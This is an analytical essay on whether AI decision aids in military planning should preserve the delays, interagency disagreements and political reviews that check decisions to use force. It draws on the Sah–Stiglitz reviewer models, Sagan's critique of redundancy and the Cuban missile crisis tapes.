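# Should AI Decision Aids Keep the Delays, Disagreements and Reviews That Check Military Planners?

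## How a military option reaches a leader, and where AI aids enter

Before a government uses force, officers usually draft a proposal, commanders and defence officials revise it, other departments comment, lawyers examine it, and a political leader decides. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to object. Armed forces have begun to use AI in this process to digest intelligence, forecast what an opponent will do and suggest plans, and much of its appeal is speed. Software that shortens these steps does no harm if they only held up decisions that would have come out the same way. But if some of them kept leaders from starting or widening wars by mistake, the software's designers have a reason to keep those steps or replace what they did.

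An *institutional friction* is any feature of an organisation that makes a decision slower or harder to take, whether or not somebody designed it as a check. *Delay* is the time between the proposal of an action and the order to carry it out. *Interagency disagreement* is conflicting advice from bodies, such as defence, diplomatic and intelligence agencies, that have different information, duties and interests. *Political review* is the examination of a military proposal by those with political or legal authority over it, such as leaders, cabinets, legislatures and legal advisers. All of these occur in even a small operation, and they are easiest to see by following one.

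### From the planning staff to the president

Suppose that missiles fired from the coast of a hostile state in the Middle East damage a US warship, and the president asks what the military could do in return. The work starts at US Central Command, one of eleven combatant commands that run American operations with forces that the Army, Navy and other services train and equip. Its planners match what they know about the launch sites with the aircraft and munitions within reach, then write up several courses of action, such as hitting the battery that fired, hitting the whole coastal missile force, or moving the ships out of range. The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual *Joint Planning* that replaced the 2011 one required a command to bring forward more than one feasible option and identify the operational and strategic risks. It also dropped the separate terms for deliberate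 and crisis planning, because both use the same process. A staff in a crisis therefore goes through the same steps as a staff with a year to spare, but has to do each one faster.

The commander, a four-star officer, sends a recommended option up the chain of command. By statute that chain runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commander, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control, a briefing for members of Congress. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may carry orders along the chain but commands no forces. The Joint Chiefs were given the job of advising, without the power to command, as a compromise after the Second World War between those who wanted the services to work together more closely, including President Truman, and those who feared that a merged military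 would become too powerful for civilians to control. The Chairman must also give senior leaders any dissenting views from the other chiefs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Department of Defense notes. If the head of the Navy thinks the strike will invite a second salvo against ships that cannot yet defend themselves, the president should hear it even when the Chairman disagrees. Meanwhile the Secretary's office, a mix of political appointees and civilian employees, reviews the plan from the civilian side.

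The proposal then goes from the Pentagon to the National Security Council, which Congress created in 1947 and which brings the president together with the heads of the main departments concerned with security. Most of the argument takes place in two committees below the Council. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the Deputy National Security Advisor convenes the Deputies Committee, which generally seats the second-in-command of each department, and the National Security Advisor convenes the Principals Committee, which generally seats the heads of whichever departments the subject touches. The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the memorandum that set up the present Council, explains that such a body is needed because security problems often do not fit neatly into a single department. Members may also propose agenda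 items, according to a summary by Pompilio for the legal publication Lawfare.

If disagreement between agencies improves the decision, it does so at this stage, by raising information that Central Command's planners might not have. The State Department may know that the ally hosting the aircraft will refuse to let them take off for this strike. An intelligence agency may suspect that a local commander fired the missiles without orders from the capital, in which case a strike on the capital's air defences would punish leaders for a decision they never made.

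Presidents can shorten or bypass this path, so they decide how many of the officials who may formally object get the chance to do so. In June 2026 Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) described a pared-back National Security Council with fewer experts on Iran policy, a process that bypassed structured interagency planning, and concern about coordination with the military and Gulf allies. Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026) cited sources who thought that staff changes could give the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, tighter day-to-day control of policymaking at the Council. Senior officials still confer. *Trump's top national security aides meet secretly at Camp David* (Ravid, 2026) reported such a meeting on Iran and Yemen in the autumn.

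Military lawyers advise the commander on targets, and lawyers in the Pentagon, the State Department, the Justice Department and the White House advise on whether the president may order the strike at all. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief, but the boundary between these powers is disputed. In *Could President Trump Rely on Legal Advice to Order the Offensive Use of Force*, Edelson reads the Constitution as letting presidents act without Congress only in an emergency, but notes that presidents since Truman have ordered offensive action on their own authority, more so since the attacks of September 2001. According to the website PolicyRisk, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and limits unauthorised deployments to 60 days. A one-night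 strike is over before either deadline, so nearly all the political review before an operation of this size happens inside the executive branch. Other states make these decisions differently but have similar checks. In Britain, the prime minister and cabinet decide, and the Attorney General advises on legality.

After the president chooses an option, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues an execute order at the direction of the Secretary of Defense. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Military Given Secret "Execute Order" on Cyber Operations* (2014) explains that an execute order goes beyond planning and marks the start of an operation. The delay in this case is the time between the planners' first proposal and that order.

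### Friction in Clausewitz's sense, and slowness nobody planned

Military writers also use "friction" in an older sense. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used it for whatever separates real war from war on paper, such as fog that hides the enemy, rain that delays a battalion, or a report that never reaches the general. People can add or remove institutional friction, which comes from the organisation itself, but they can't abolish Clausewitz's kind by reorganising a ministry. The two kinds interact. Because reports arrive late and contain errors, a committee that waits a day may know something that it would not have known if it had met at once.

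Some institutional friction is deliberate, such as the Chairman's duty to pass on dissent, which Congress wrote into law. Other friction is accidental. An official is asleep in another time zone, a document sits on the wrong classified network, or two offices both believe the decision is theirs. The U.S. military had the last of these problems until 1986, because it was unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders were ultimately in charge of an operation. Some observers blamed that confusion for the failed attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 and for the troubles of the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983. Congress resolved it with the Goldwater-Nichols Act, a change that few people, if any, would want to reverse.

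Whether a delay or review was intended is a poor guide to whether it is useful, however. An accidental delay may give an ambassador's cable time to arrive, while a carefully designed review may become a routine sign-off.

### Escalation, and the resort to force

The harm that checks might prevent is escalation, which RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on participants' perceptions, one side can cross one without knowing it is there. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders took the introduction of a new weapon as a major escalation.

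RAND distinguishes three ways this happens. In *deliberate* escalation, an actor knowingly crosses a threshold hoping to gain from it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. In *inadvertent* escalation, an actor acts intentionally but does not expect the other side to see the action as escalatory. The Tomahawks are a small example and the Korean War is a large one. In 1950 United Nations forces expelled the North Korean army from the south and then drove north. Their leaders considered the chance that China would intervene and dismissed it, but China did intervene. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work on Chinese records suggests that the provocation was the crossing of the 38th parallel, much further south, and that the Americans and their allies had not grasped what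 crossing it meant. *Accidental* escalation follows from events that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, the Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they are useless against inadvertent escalation, because the person escalating does not see that there is a choice to make. In that case, it helps to have someone who knows how the other side will interpret the act and who speaks up before the order goes out. Accidents call for better equipment, clearer orders and better training. These categories can overlap. A leader who retaliates for an attack that never happened, because of a false report, escalates both deliberately and by accident. Any software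 that supplies reports to leaders can affect the risk of this kind of escalation.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that incidents can escalate a crisis but that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a fair caution against exaggerating how often accidents or commanders acting alone start wars. It applies much less to inadvertent escalation. In 1950, leaders on both sides authorised what their armies did, but one side had misjudged the other.

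Escalation can happen before or during a war. The *resort to force* is narrower, covering only the decision to begin using armed force and not decisions about conduct, meaning how to fight once the fighting is under way. Erskine and Miller (2026) explain in *Computer says, "war"* that the United Nations Charter governs the resort to force, while international humanitarian law governs conduct. Whether to strike the coastal battery at all is a question about the resort to force. Which bomb to use and when the fewest civilians will be nearby are questions about conduct. Most public argument about military AI concerns conduct, and Erskine and Miller want more attention for what they call the war-room.

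### What an AI decision aid does

An *AI decision aid* is software that uses AI to analyse information, predict outcomes or recommend actions while a human keeps the formal decision. Computerised decision support goes back to the 1970s, when it relied on hand-built decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns learned from data. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes current aids that parse raw intelligence, combine many sources into one picture, and then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. Language models can now also write the briefing.

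In the coastal strike, such software could be used at almost any stage. At Central Command it might combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted calls to locate the launcher, then draft the menu of options and rank one first. Further up, a language model might condense forty pages of departmental comments to one for the Principals Committee, and an objection could be lost without anyone having decided to drop it. Software might also forecast the hostile state's response. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can calculate with justified confidence whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach the battery and return. There are no accurate models for predicting whether the other government will retaliate, and little data because wars are uncommon, but the software may display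 both answers in the same way.

An *autonomous weapon*, unlike a decision aid, selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have existed for decades and include some missiles that home in on radars. A decision aid gives its output to a person, however closely that output is tied to killing. Lavender, an Israeli system that scores individuals as possible targets, is a decision aid because a person is supposed to approve each strike. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type often don't apply to the other. The central worry about autonomous weapons is reliability, while the worry about decision aids is that people hand over judgement they ought to exercise themselves.

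Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI aids already shape decisions to go to war. In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller called the influence limited and indirect, and expected it to grow. In their 2026 article, they treat more direct use as imminent and inevitable, but concede that this forecast is still speculative.

### A human in the loop

Governments usually respond to such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Erskine and Miller define the phrase to mean that humans take an active part in the decision and that no action happens unless a human initiates it. The promise has wide support in the case of nuclear weapons. The United States has repeated it since 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use them.

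The promise to keep a human in the loop settles who gives the order and very little else. If software located the launcher, predicted a mild response, ranked the options and wrote the summary, and the president read the summary and said yes, a human would have been in the loop. That would be true even if the president didn't understand where the prediction came from, had no time to doubt it, or never saw the fourth-ranked option. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders' roles could shrink to endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor audit.

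*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking, makes this more likely. Experiments have tested for it in soldiers as well as civilians. CSET describes a version that affects whole organisations, in which a tool that seems easy to use can lead a headquarters to make hasty decisions with too few people involved.

Several people in the loop are safer than one only if they can catch each other's mistakes. *Independent reviewers* are reviewers whose errors do not come from the same source. The United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and Erskine and Miller expect them to build separate AI systems, so a leader may have to weigh competing AI assessments during a crisis. They count this as a complication, but it may also be a protection if the systems are separate. If all eighteen put the same question to the same model with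 the same satellite pictures, they are in effect giving the leader a single opinion.

### Copying a check and keeping its function

Suppose a ministry decides its new software has made planning too fast and wants to restore some of the old checks. The simple way is to *copy the check*, or reproduce its outward form. The old process took twelve hours, so the software now locks the "approve" button for twelve hours. But the old delay was useful only because of the information that arrived during it, such as a second satellite pass, a call from the ally, or the news that the local commander had fired without orders. If nobody uses the locked period to find anything out, the ministry gets the delay without the benefit, and the hostile state has had twelve hours to move its launchers.

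*Keeping the check's function* means still getting what the friction achieved, such as new information or a real objection, however that is done. For example, the software might not mark an option as ready until someone has used a source other than the one that located the battery to assess who ordered the missile launch, which could take twenty minutes or two days. Similarly, a box labelled "legal review complete" preserves only the form of legal review. A lawyer who sees the intelligence behind the recommendation, and can stop the order by refusing approval, serves the review's purpose even if this takes only fifteen minutes.

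## When a friction counts as a safety feature

Building a lawyer's refusal or a second look at the intelligence into new software costs money and time, so a ministry should bother only if the original check was worth having. The argument that AI aids should inherit the old checks therefore needs more than the observation that AI speeds up planning. It has four premises:

1. Existing frictions stop some unwarranted escalation.
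2. They prevent more harm than they cause.
3. AI aids will weaken them unless someone designs the aids otherwise.
4. Designers can build aids that keep the frictions' benefit at an acceptable cost.

In this argument, escalation is *unwarranted* if leaders would have rejected it after hearing everything their own government could have told them at the time. This definition excludes disasters that could be recognized only in hindsight, because no review would have stopped them.

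### What would refute the premises

Decision records could show that frictions stop nothing. If historians compared planners' first proposals with the orders that leaders signed, and found that reviewers almost never changed anything important, the reviews would be a formality. Comparisons between countries could point the same way, if governments with many reviewers blundered into wars as often as governments with few, after allowing for differences in their enemies and alliances. Both tests could miss a check that works, because officers who expect the lawyers to refuse an option may never write it down.

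Whether frictions do more good than harm is harder to settle, because it means counting things that did not happen. The claim that they do would be false if delays had often let a war start or continue, for instance because a ceasefire offer expired while departments argued over it. The answer may also differ from one friction to another, which is a reason to judge each separately.

AI might not weaken the checks. Software that drafts options in an hour instead of a day leaves reviewers the rest of the day, provided the leader doesn't shorten the deadline. Experiments would count against the third premise if they found that staffs with AI aids raised as many objections, and changed as many plans, as staffs without them. The premise would gain support if agencies that used to reach their own conclusions now drew on one AI source, even if nobody skipped a step.

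Evidence about design should come from how officers behave in exercises. The fourth premise is doubtful if they click through the built-in checks, or if the checks slow a headquarters so much that it loses to an opponent without them.

The conclusion depends on which premise fails. If frictions have no protective value, faster software is an improvement. If they are valuable and AI leaves them intact, the software needs no special design to preserve them. But if they are valuable, AI weakens them and no design preserves them, governments should keep the software out of decisions to resort to force rather than use it without those checks.

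### Three reviewers who must all approve

The second premise most needs arithmetic, which Sah and Stiglitz (1986) supplied in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They compared ways of arranging people who make mistakes, with firms and bureaucracies in mind. An organisation receives good and bad projects, and its reviewers sometimes reject the good ones and accept the bad ones. In what they call a *hierarchy*, each reviewer forwards only the projects he or she approves, so a project goes ahead only if every reviewer says yes. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, as when an inventor whom one firm turns away sells the idea to another.

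If n reviewers judge a proposal independently and each approves it with probability p, all of them approve it with probability pⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer approves a sound military proposal with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.3. A single reviewer would pass 90% of sound proposals and 30% of unsound ones. Requiring three approvals would lower those rates to 72.9% (0.9³) and 2.7% (0.3³). The two extra reviewers would stop most of the unsound proposals that one reviewer would let through, but they would also raise the share of sound proposals rejected from 10% to 27.1%.

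This depends on the reviewers judging independently, as Sah and Stiglitz assume. Suppose instead that all three rely on one judgement, such as a single assessment of who ordered the missile launch, which each reads and none can question. If that assessment misleads one reviewer, it misleads all three, and the figures go back to 90% and 30%. If they share a judgement on half of all proposals and judge independently on the other half, the figures are the averages of the two cases, 81.45% and 16.35%. Sharing a judgement half the time therefore lets through about six times as many unsound proposals as full independence, though the president sees three signatures in both cases.

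| Arrangement | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Three independent reviewers, all must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve, shared judgement half the time | 81.45% | 16.35% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve, shared judgement always | 90% | 30% |
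| Three independent reviewers, two must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Designers of AI systems face the same problem when they use several models to check one another. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) links the number of votes such a committee should require to how its members' errors correlate.

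The reviewers in the model all want the same thing, differ only in judgement, and can only approve or reject a plan. In practice, a diplomat who knows that an ally will close its airfields can get the plan changed instead. Reviewers may also have different goals. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make and may want a different policy from the political leader they serve. Such an agency might block a sound plan because it dislikes the policy, and its objection would look much like an honest one.

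### When a third reviewer is worth having

Let u be the share of proposals that are unsound, L the harm from carrying out an unsound one, and B the harm from blocking a sound one. The third reviewer sees only what the other two have passed, which is 9% of the unsound proposals and 81% of the sound ones. He or she stops seven in ten of the unsound ones that arrive, or 6.3% of all unsound proposals, and one in ten of the sound ones, or 8.1% of all sound proposals. If the review itself costs nothing, it is worth having when

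0.063 × u × L > 0.081 × (1 − u) × B,

which is the same as saying that the ratio uL / (1 − u)B must exceed 9/7, or about 1.29.

If carrying out an unsound proposal does as much harm as blocking a sound one, the third reviewer is worth adding only when more than 56% of proposals are unsound. That threshold falls to 11.4% if carrying out an unsound proposal does ten times the harm, and to 1.3% if it does a hundred times the harm. The severity of the worst mistake alone can therefore justify another reviewer before a war, even if planners seldom make such a mistake.

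The case for another reviewer weakens quickly with each one added. With these probabilities, the ratio needed to justify one more reviewer triples each time, from 3/7 for the second to 9/7 for the third and 27/7, or about 3.86, for the fourth. Suppose one proposal in five is unsound and carrying it out does ten times the harm of blocking a sound one. The ratio is then 2.5, so a third reviewer is justified but a fourth is not. Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) gives a general formula for the best number of levels, which yields 3.05 in this case. It also proves that the best number rises as the proposals get worse and falls as each review gets more expensive.

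Reviews take time, at least. In the same example, with harm measured in units of one blocked sound proposal, the third reviewer prevents 0.126 units of harm per proposal and causes 0.065, a net gain of about 0.061. If the three reviewers share a judgement half the time, the third can change the outcome only in the other half, so the gain falls to about 0.031, while the review takes just as long. If the burden of the review is equivalent to 0.05 units of harm, adding the third reviewer is worthwhile when the reviewers are independent, but not when they share a judgement half the time.

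Some of that delay comes from holding reviews one after another, which Sah and Stiglitz point out makes a hierarchy the slowest of the arrangements they compare. In their model, a committee whose members review each proposal at the same time and must all agree approves exactly the same proposals, and does so sooner. The committee does more work, because every member must examine proposals that an earlier reviewer in a hierarchy would have rejected. For a government deciding on a strike, a shorter wait is usually worth a few more hours of staff work.

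### The same reviewers can block a step back

The same arithmetic applies to proposals to attack and proposals to stand down. After the missile attack on the warship, one option was to move the ships out of range. If that option is sound but needs the same three approvals as a strike, the reviewers will block it 27.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. A government that adds reviewers to prevent escalation also makes it harder to de-escalate, unless it exempts proposals to de-escalate from the extra reviews.

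The problem can get worse once fighting has begun, because doing nothing has a different result. Before a war, refusing approval preserves the peace, but during a bombing campaign, refusing to approve a halt lets the bombing continue. Sah and Stiglitz show that a rule under which a project goes ahead unless every reviewer vetoes it is equivalent to a polyarchy, where one supporter is enough. Suppose that three reviewers each independently back an unsound campaign 30% of the time, whether it is still a proposal or already under way. The campaign starts 2.7% of the time if starting it requires unanimity, but continues 65.7% of the time if stopping it does.

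An obvious remedy is to require several approvals to escalate but only one to pause. In the model, 99.9% of sound pauses would then pass, as would 65.7% of unsound ones. That may be tolerable for a twelve-hour halt in air strikes, because a government can resume them, but it would be reckless for a withdrawal that leaves an ally exposed. The lighter rule therefore suits steps that are easy to reverse. Officials must also be able to tell pauses from escalations. If an opponent may read ships moving out of range as preparation for a strike, the move needs the diplomats' scrutiny even if it was meant as a retreat.

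### Redundancy and its failures

Administrators have long treated overlapping offices as waste. The best-known defence of overlap, the political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), begins with an emergency landing that he lived through as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau credits an airliner's reliability to this kind of spare capacity, and he thought government offices needed it too. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that enough unreliable parts, suitably arranged, can make a reliable whole.

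Landau also warned that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error, a passage reprinted in *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk. The blog gives the example of the Pentagon, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and could not have known how excessive that was until a second company, SpaceX, offered launches for under $100 million. A second intelligence agency is useful in the same way, since a leader who hears only one estimate of an enemy's intentions has nothing to compare it with.

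Whether three reviewers are redundant in Landau's sense depends on the mistake. An unsound strike goes ahead only if all three fail to stop it, so they back each other up against that mistake. But a sound strike goes ahead only if all three judge it correctly, and the chance of that falls as more required approvals are added. If a hundred independent steps each succeed 99% of the time, all of them succeed together only 36.6% of the time. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends Landau's theory to cover both kinds of mistake, using NASA and the loss of the space shuttle as its case.

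Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, challenged the assumption that the parts do not affect each other's performance. After the attacks of September 2001, American experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards might make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Redundancy can fail through *common-mode error*, a single fault that disables all the parts together. A second engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all its engines, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring it down. Likewise, each new guard might be working for terrorists. Three reviewers who rely on one flawed assessment are a milder case, because they protect no better than one reviewer would. An extra reviewer makes things worse if they introduce a new fault, for instance by circulating a false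 report that the others believe.

Sagan's next reason is *shirking*: people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects this happened with the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than a hundred people had reviewed it. In the three-reviewer model, a modest amount of shirking cancels the benefit of adding a reviewer. Two careful reviewers who each approve 30% of unsound proposals together pass 9%. If adding a third leads all three to approve 45% each, together they also pass about 9%. This can happen even if reviewers aren't lazy. When Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy chose looser ones than those in a polyarchy because they knew that someone else would look at the proposal too.

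Sagan's last objection is *overcompensation*, or taking more risks because one feels protected, as some drivers do when they wear seat belts. Planners might submit rasher proposals because they trust the lawyers to catch them. In the example above, though, the share of unsound proposals would have to rise from one in five to two in three for as many to get past three reviewers as got past two. Overcompensation therefore looks like the weakest of Sagan's objections, at least if the reviewers stay alert and independent. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and likewise found that overcompensation alone did not make the extra guards counterproductive, although it left the force more vulnerable to common-mode error. Common-mode error could make them counterproductive, and shirking made this worse.

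Norman adds that dedicated workers get around safety measures that stop them doing their jobs, so designers may struggle to keep a check's benefit. Workers prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. A staff officer who must deliver a plan by dawn has the same motive, and probably a better reason, to click past a warning.

It is still unclear how much these effects matter in practice. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) pointed out that the alarming results come from assumptions about how much guards shirk. Sagan's illustration takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each guard added, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead assumed that each added guard cut the others' effectiveness by 15% of what remained, the collapse disappeared. With a cut of 5%, the force's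 effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there well past fifteen guards. More people can also make new safeguards possible, such as a rule that nobody handles a weapon alone. Bunn found no public data on which curve is right. He proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, and having teams independent of the guards design the tests.

Defence ministries could do the same with reviewers. An exercise team could plant unsound proposals among the real ones and count how many get through with two reviewers and with three, and with and without a shared AI assessment. It would also have to check what the reviewers turned down, which organisations rarely do. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows why in a hypothetical case where three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers for a conference and human experts accept 120 of those. If the AI reviewers tend to make the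 same mistakes, they have missed at least 150 other acceptable papers, and adding a fourth reviewer like them would recover at most 30. The organisers can confirm the misses only by having experts read a sample of the 800 papers that no AI reviewer picked.

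## Delay: what time does in a crisis

Each extra reviewer adds delay, but delay can also improve the decision. After the attack on the warship, it allowed time for news of who had ordered the missile launch to arrive. Anger in Washington may also fade, and the staff may develop an option nobody thought of in the first hour. The hostile state may apologise or pull back its launchers, though only if it knows that a decision is coming.

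The Cuban missile crisis of 16 to 28 October 1962 is the best case for studying the effects of delay, because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings. The Americans deliberated in secret for six days, then made the crisis public and waited six more for the Soviet Union to decide how to respond.

### Six days in secret

On Tuesday 16 October Kennedy learned that a U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called in about fifteen advisers, later known as the ExComm. In the JFK Library's transcript of their first meeting, he lists a strike on the missiles alone, a wider air strike and an invasion, and says, "We're certainly going to do number one." McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to ask whether Kennedy had ruled out diplomacy.

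Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* transcribes the session that followed that evening. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, warned that nobody had thought through the consequences of a strike. He also sketched a course between diplomacy and bombing, in which the United States would blockade further offensive weapons, watch the island openly, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made an offensive move. Within about eight hours, then, McNamara had outlined a rough version of the option that Kennedy eventually chose.

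Officials spent most of the following days finding out what the other options involved. On Tuesday the CIA knew of three sites, which might hold 16 to 24 missiles. By Sunday officials assumed that about 48 missiles were on the island and had located about 30 of them, at eight or nine sites, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). General Maxwell Taylor, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could promise to destroy at best 90% of the located missiles, or about 27, which would have left about 21 on the island.

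The strike had also grown beyond the small, limited one that Kennedy had favoured on the first day. On Tuesday McNamara put the minimum at 50 to 100 sorties (single flights by single aircraft). By Sunday the plan needed about 350 for the missiles and their defences, and 500 if it included the Soviet-built fighters and bombers. McNamara, Taylor and the general who had planned the attack expected the strike to end in an invasion.

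The question also changed, from how to destroy the missiles to which action "lessens the chances of a nuclear exchange", as President Kennedy put it in a taped discussion quoted by History News Network. His brother Robert, the attorney general, describes what the advisers did next in *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. By Thursday night most of them favoured a blockade, but the president's questions split them again. On Friday they divided into groups, wrote up each course in detail, swapped papers and criticised each other's drafts. The blockade group had to supply a legal basis, a plan for winning Latin American support and procedures for stopping ships. On Monday 22 October the president announced a naval "quarantine".

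Both brothers later said that a one-day deadline would have produced a worse choice. In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded that December, the president doubted that in the first 24 hours they would have "chosen as prudently as we finally did". Robert Kennedy thought a decision made that fast would have carried far greater risks. People tend to praise the way they made a choice that worked out well, but the president also offered a comparison. Several members of Congress, who first saw the evidence on Monday, wanted a different course, and Senators Richard Russell and J. William Fulbright argued for an invasion. The president believed that they too would have come to agree with him if they had had the same five days to deliberate.

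The Joint Chiefs had most of those days and hardly changed their position. On Friday General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told the president that a blockade would lead "right into war" and was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). When the Soviets agreed to withdraw on 28 October, one senior officer suggested attacking the next day anyway, according to Robert Kennedy. The extra days seem to have helped the advisers who used them to ask what would happen after a strike, but did little for officers who thought they already knew.

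Secrecy gave Kennedy days for review but reduced the number of reviewers. He expected the news to leak within two or three days, and McNamara guessed a week. To keep it secret that long, Kennedy let only a handful of people in the State Department know and kept the news from Congress.

### What Robert Kennedy remembered

The tapes of the crisis meetings reveal a rougher debate than Robert Kennedy described in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The memoir presents him as the leading dove, and readers have often concluded from it that calm discussion prevailed. On the first evening, though, he wondered aloud whether to "get it over with, and take our losses", and whether the United States could find a pretext for war, as it had when the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in 1898. The historian Sheldon Stern, who heard the tapes while working at the Kennedy Library, calls the memoir's account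 of the meetings largely fictional in *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* (History News Network). The memoir also makes McNamara the blockade's strongest advocate by Wednesday. At about that time, *Theodore Sorensen's memorandum*, written by the president's counsel, still listed McNamara among the supporters of a larger air strike, with a blockade as his probable second choice.

In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, Stern goes a little too far in the other direction when he maintains that Robert Kennedy accepted the blockade only after the president had announced it. The notes of the Sunday meeting, a day before the announcement, show that Kennedy opposed an air strike as "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and asked to begin with a blockade. If he moved from favoring invasion on Tuesday to favoring a blockade by Sunday, that change is better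 evidence for the value of five days' delay than his memoir's portrait of him as a dove. The change did not last, since Stern quotes him reviving the idea of bombing the following week.

### Six days in public

Once Kennedy had spoken, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could respond. At a meeting on Tuesday 23 October, transcribed by Zelikow and May in *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council on the Cuban Missile*, the president predicted that any ship carrying weapons would turn round before the Navy could seize it. Several ships did turn round. On Friday Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, and on Saturday he demanded that American missiles leave Turkey as well.

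That Saturday a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Robert Kennedy recalled that there was at first almost unanimous agreement to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident, then postponed the attack. That night he had his brother assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would soon be removed, a trade that most of the ExComm had opposed. On Sunday morning Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A dawn attack would probably have come before his answer arrived.

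Some of the waiting did no good. In the interview where he praised his five days of discussion, the president also complained that the State Department had taken many weeks to answer a Soviet note. If nobody pushed, he said, "you can wait while the world collapses". Khrushchev's Friday letter took most of the day to get from Moscow to Washington, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline so that this would not happen again.

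Waiting also removed one of Kennedy's options. McNamara had insisted on the first morning that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational, because a surviving crew might fire. By Sunday 21 October, crews could launch between 8 and 12 missiles with two and a half to four hours' notice. Taylor had at first wanted a few days for better photographs, saying there was "no hurry in our book". By Saturday he was warning that delay would give the Soviets time to hide their missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. Photographs taken on Monday partly supported his warning, showing that three missiles were missing from one site and that crews had camouflaged others. Taylor also feared that once the missiles were ready, the United States could never again threaten to invade.

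Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon made a subtler objection on the first day. He said a public build-up would force the Soviets to commit themselves to retaliating, while a sudden strike followed by a statement that it was over might let them back down. Nobody can test that now, but later disclosures count against a quick strike. Soviet nuclear warheads had been in Cuba since early October, along with smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invading army. American reconnaissance never confirmed this during the crisis, so even on the first day McNamara's rule offered less safety than he thought.

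### Accidents while forces wait on alert

A leader who waits in public usually waits with armed forces on alert, and alerts cause accidents. Sagan collected American examples in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. His alarm spread to other bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong signal. Pilots there believed that war had begun and prepared to take off in interceptors carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape when a satellite came over the horizon.

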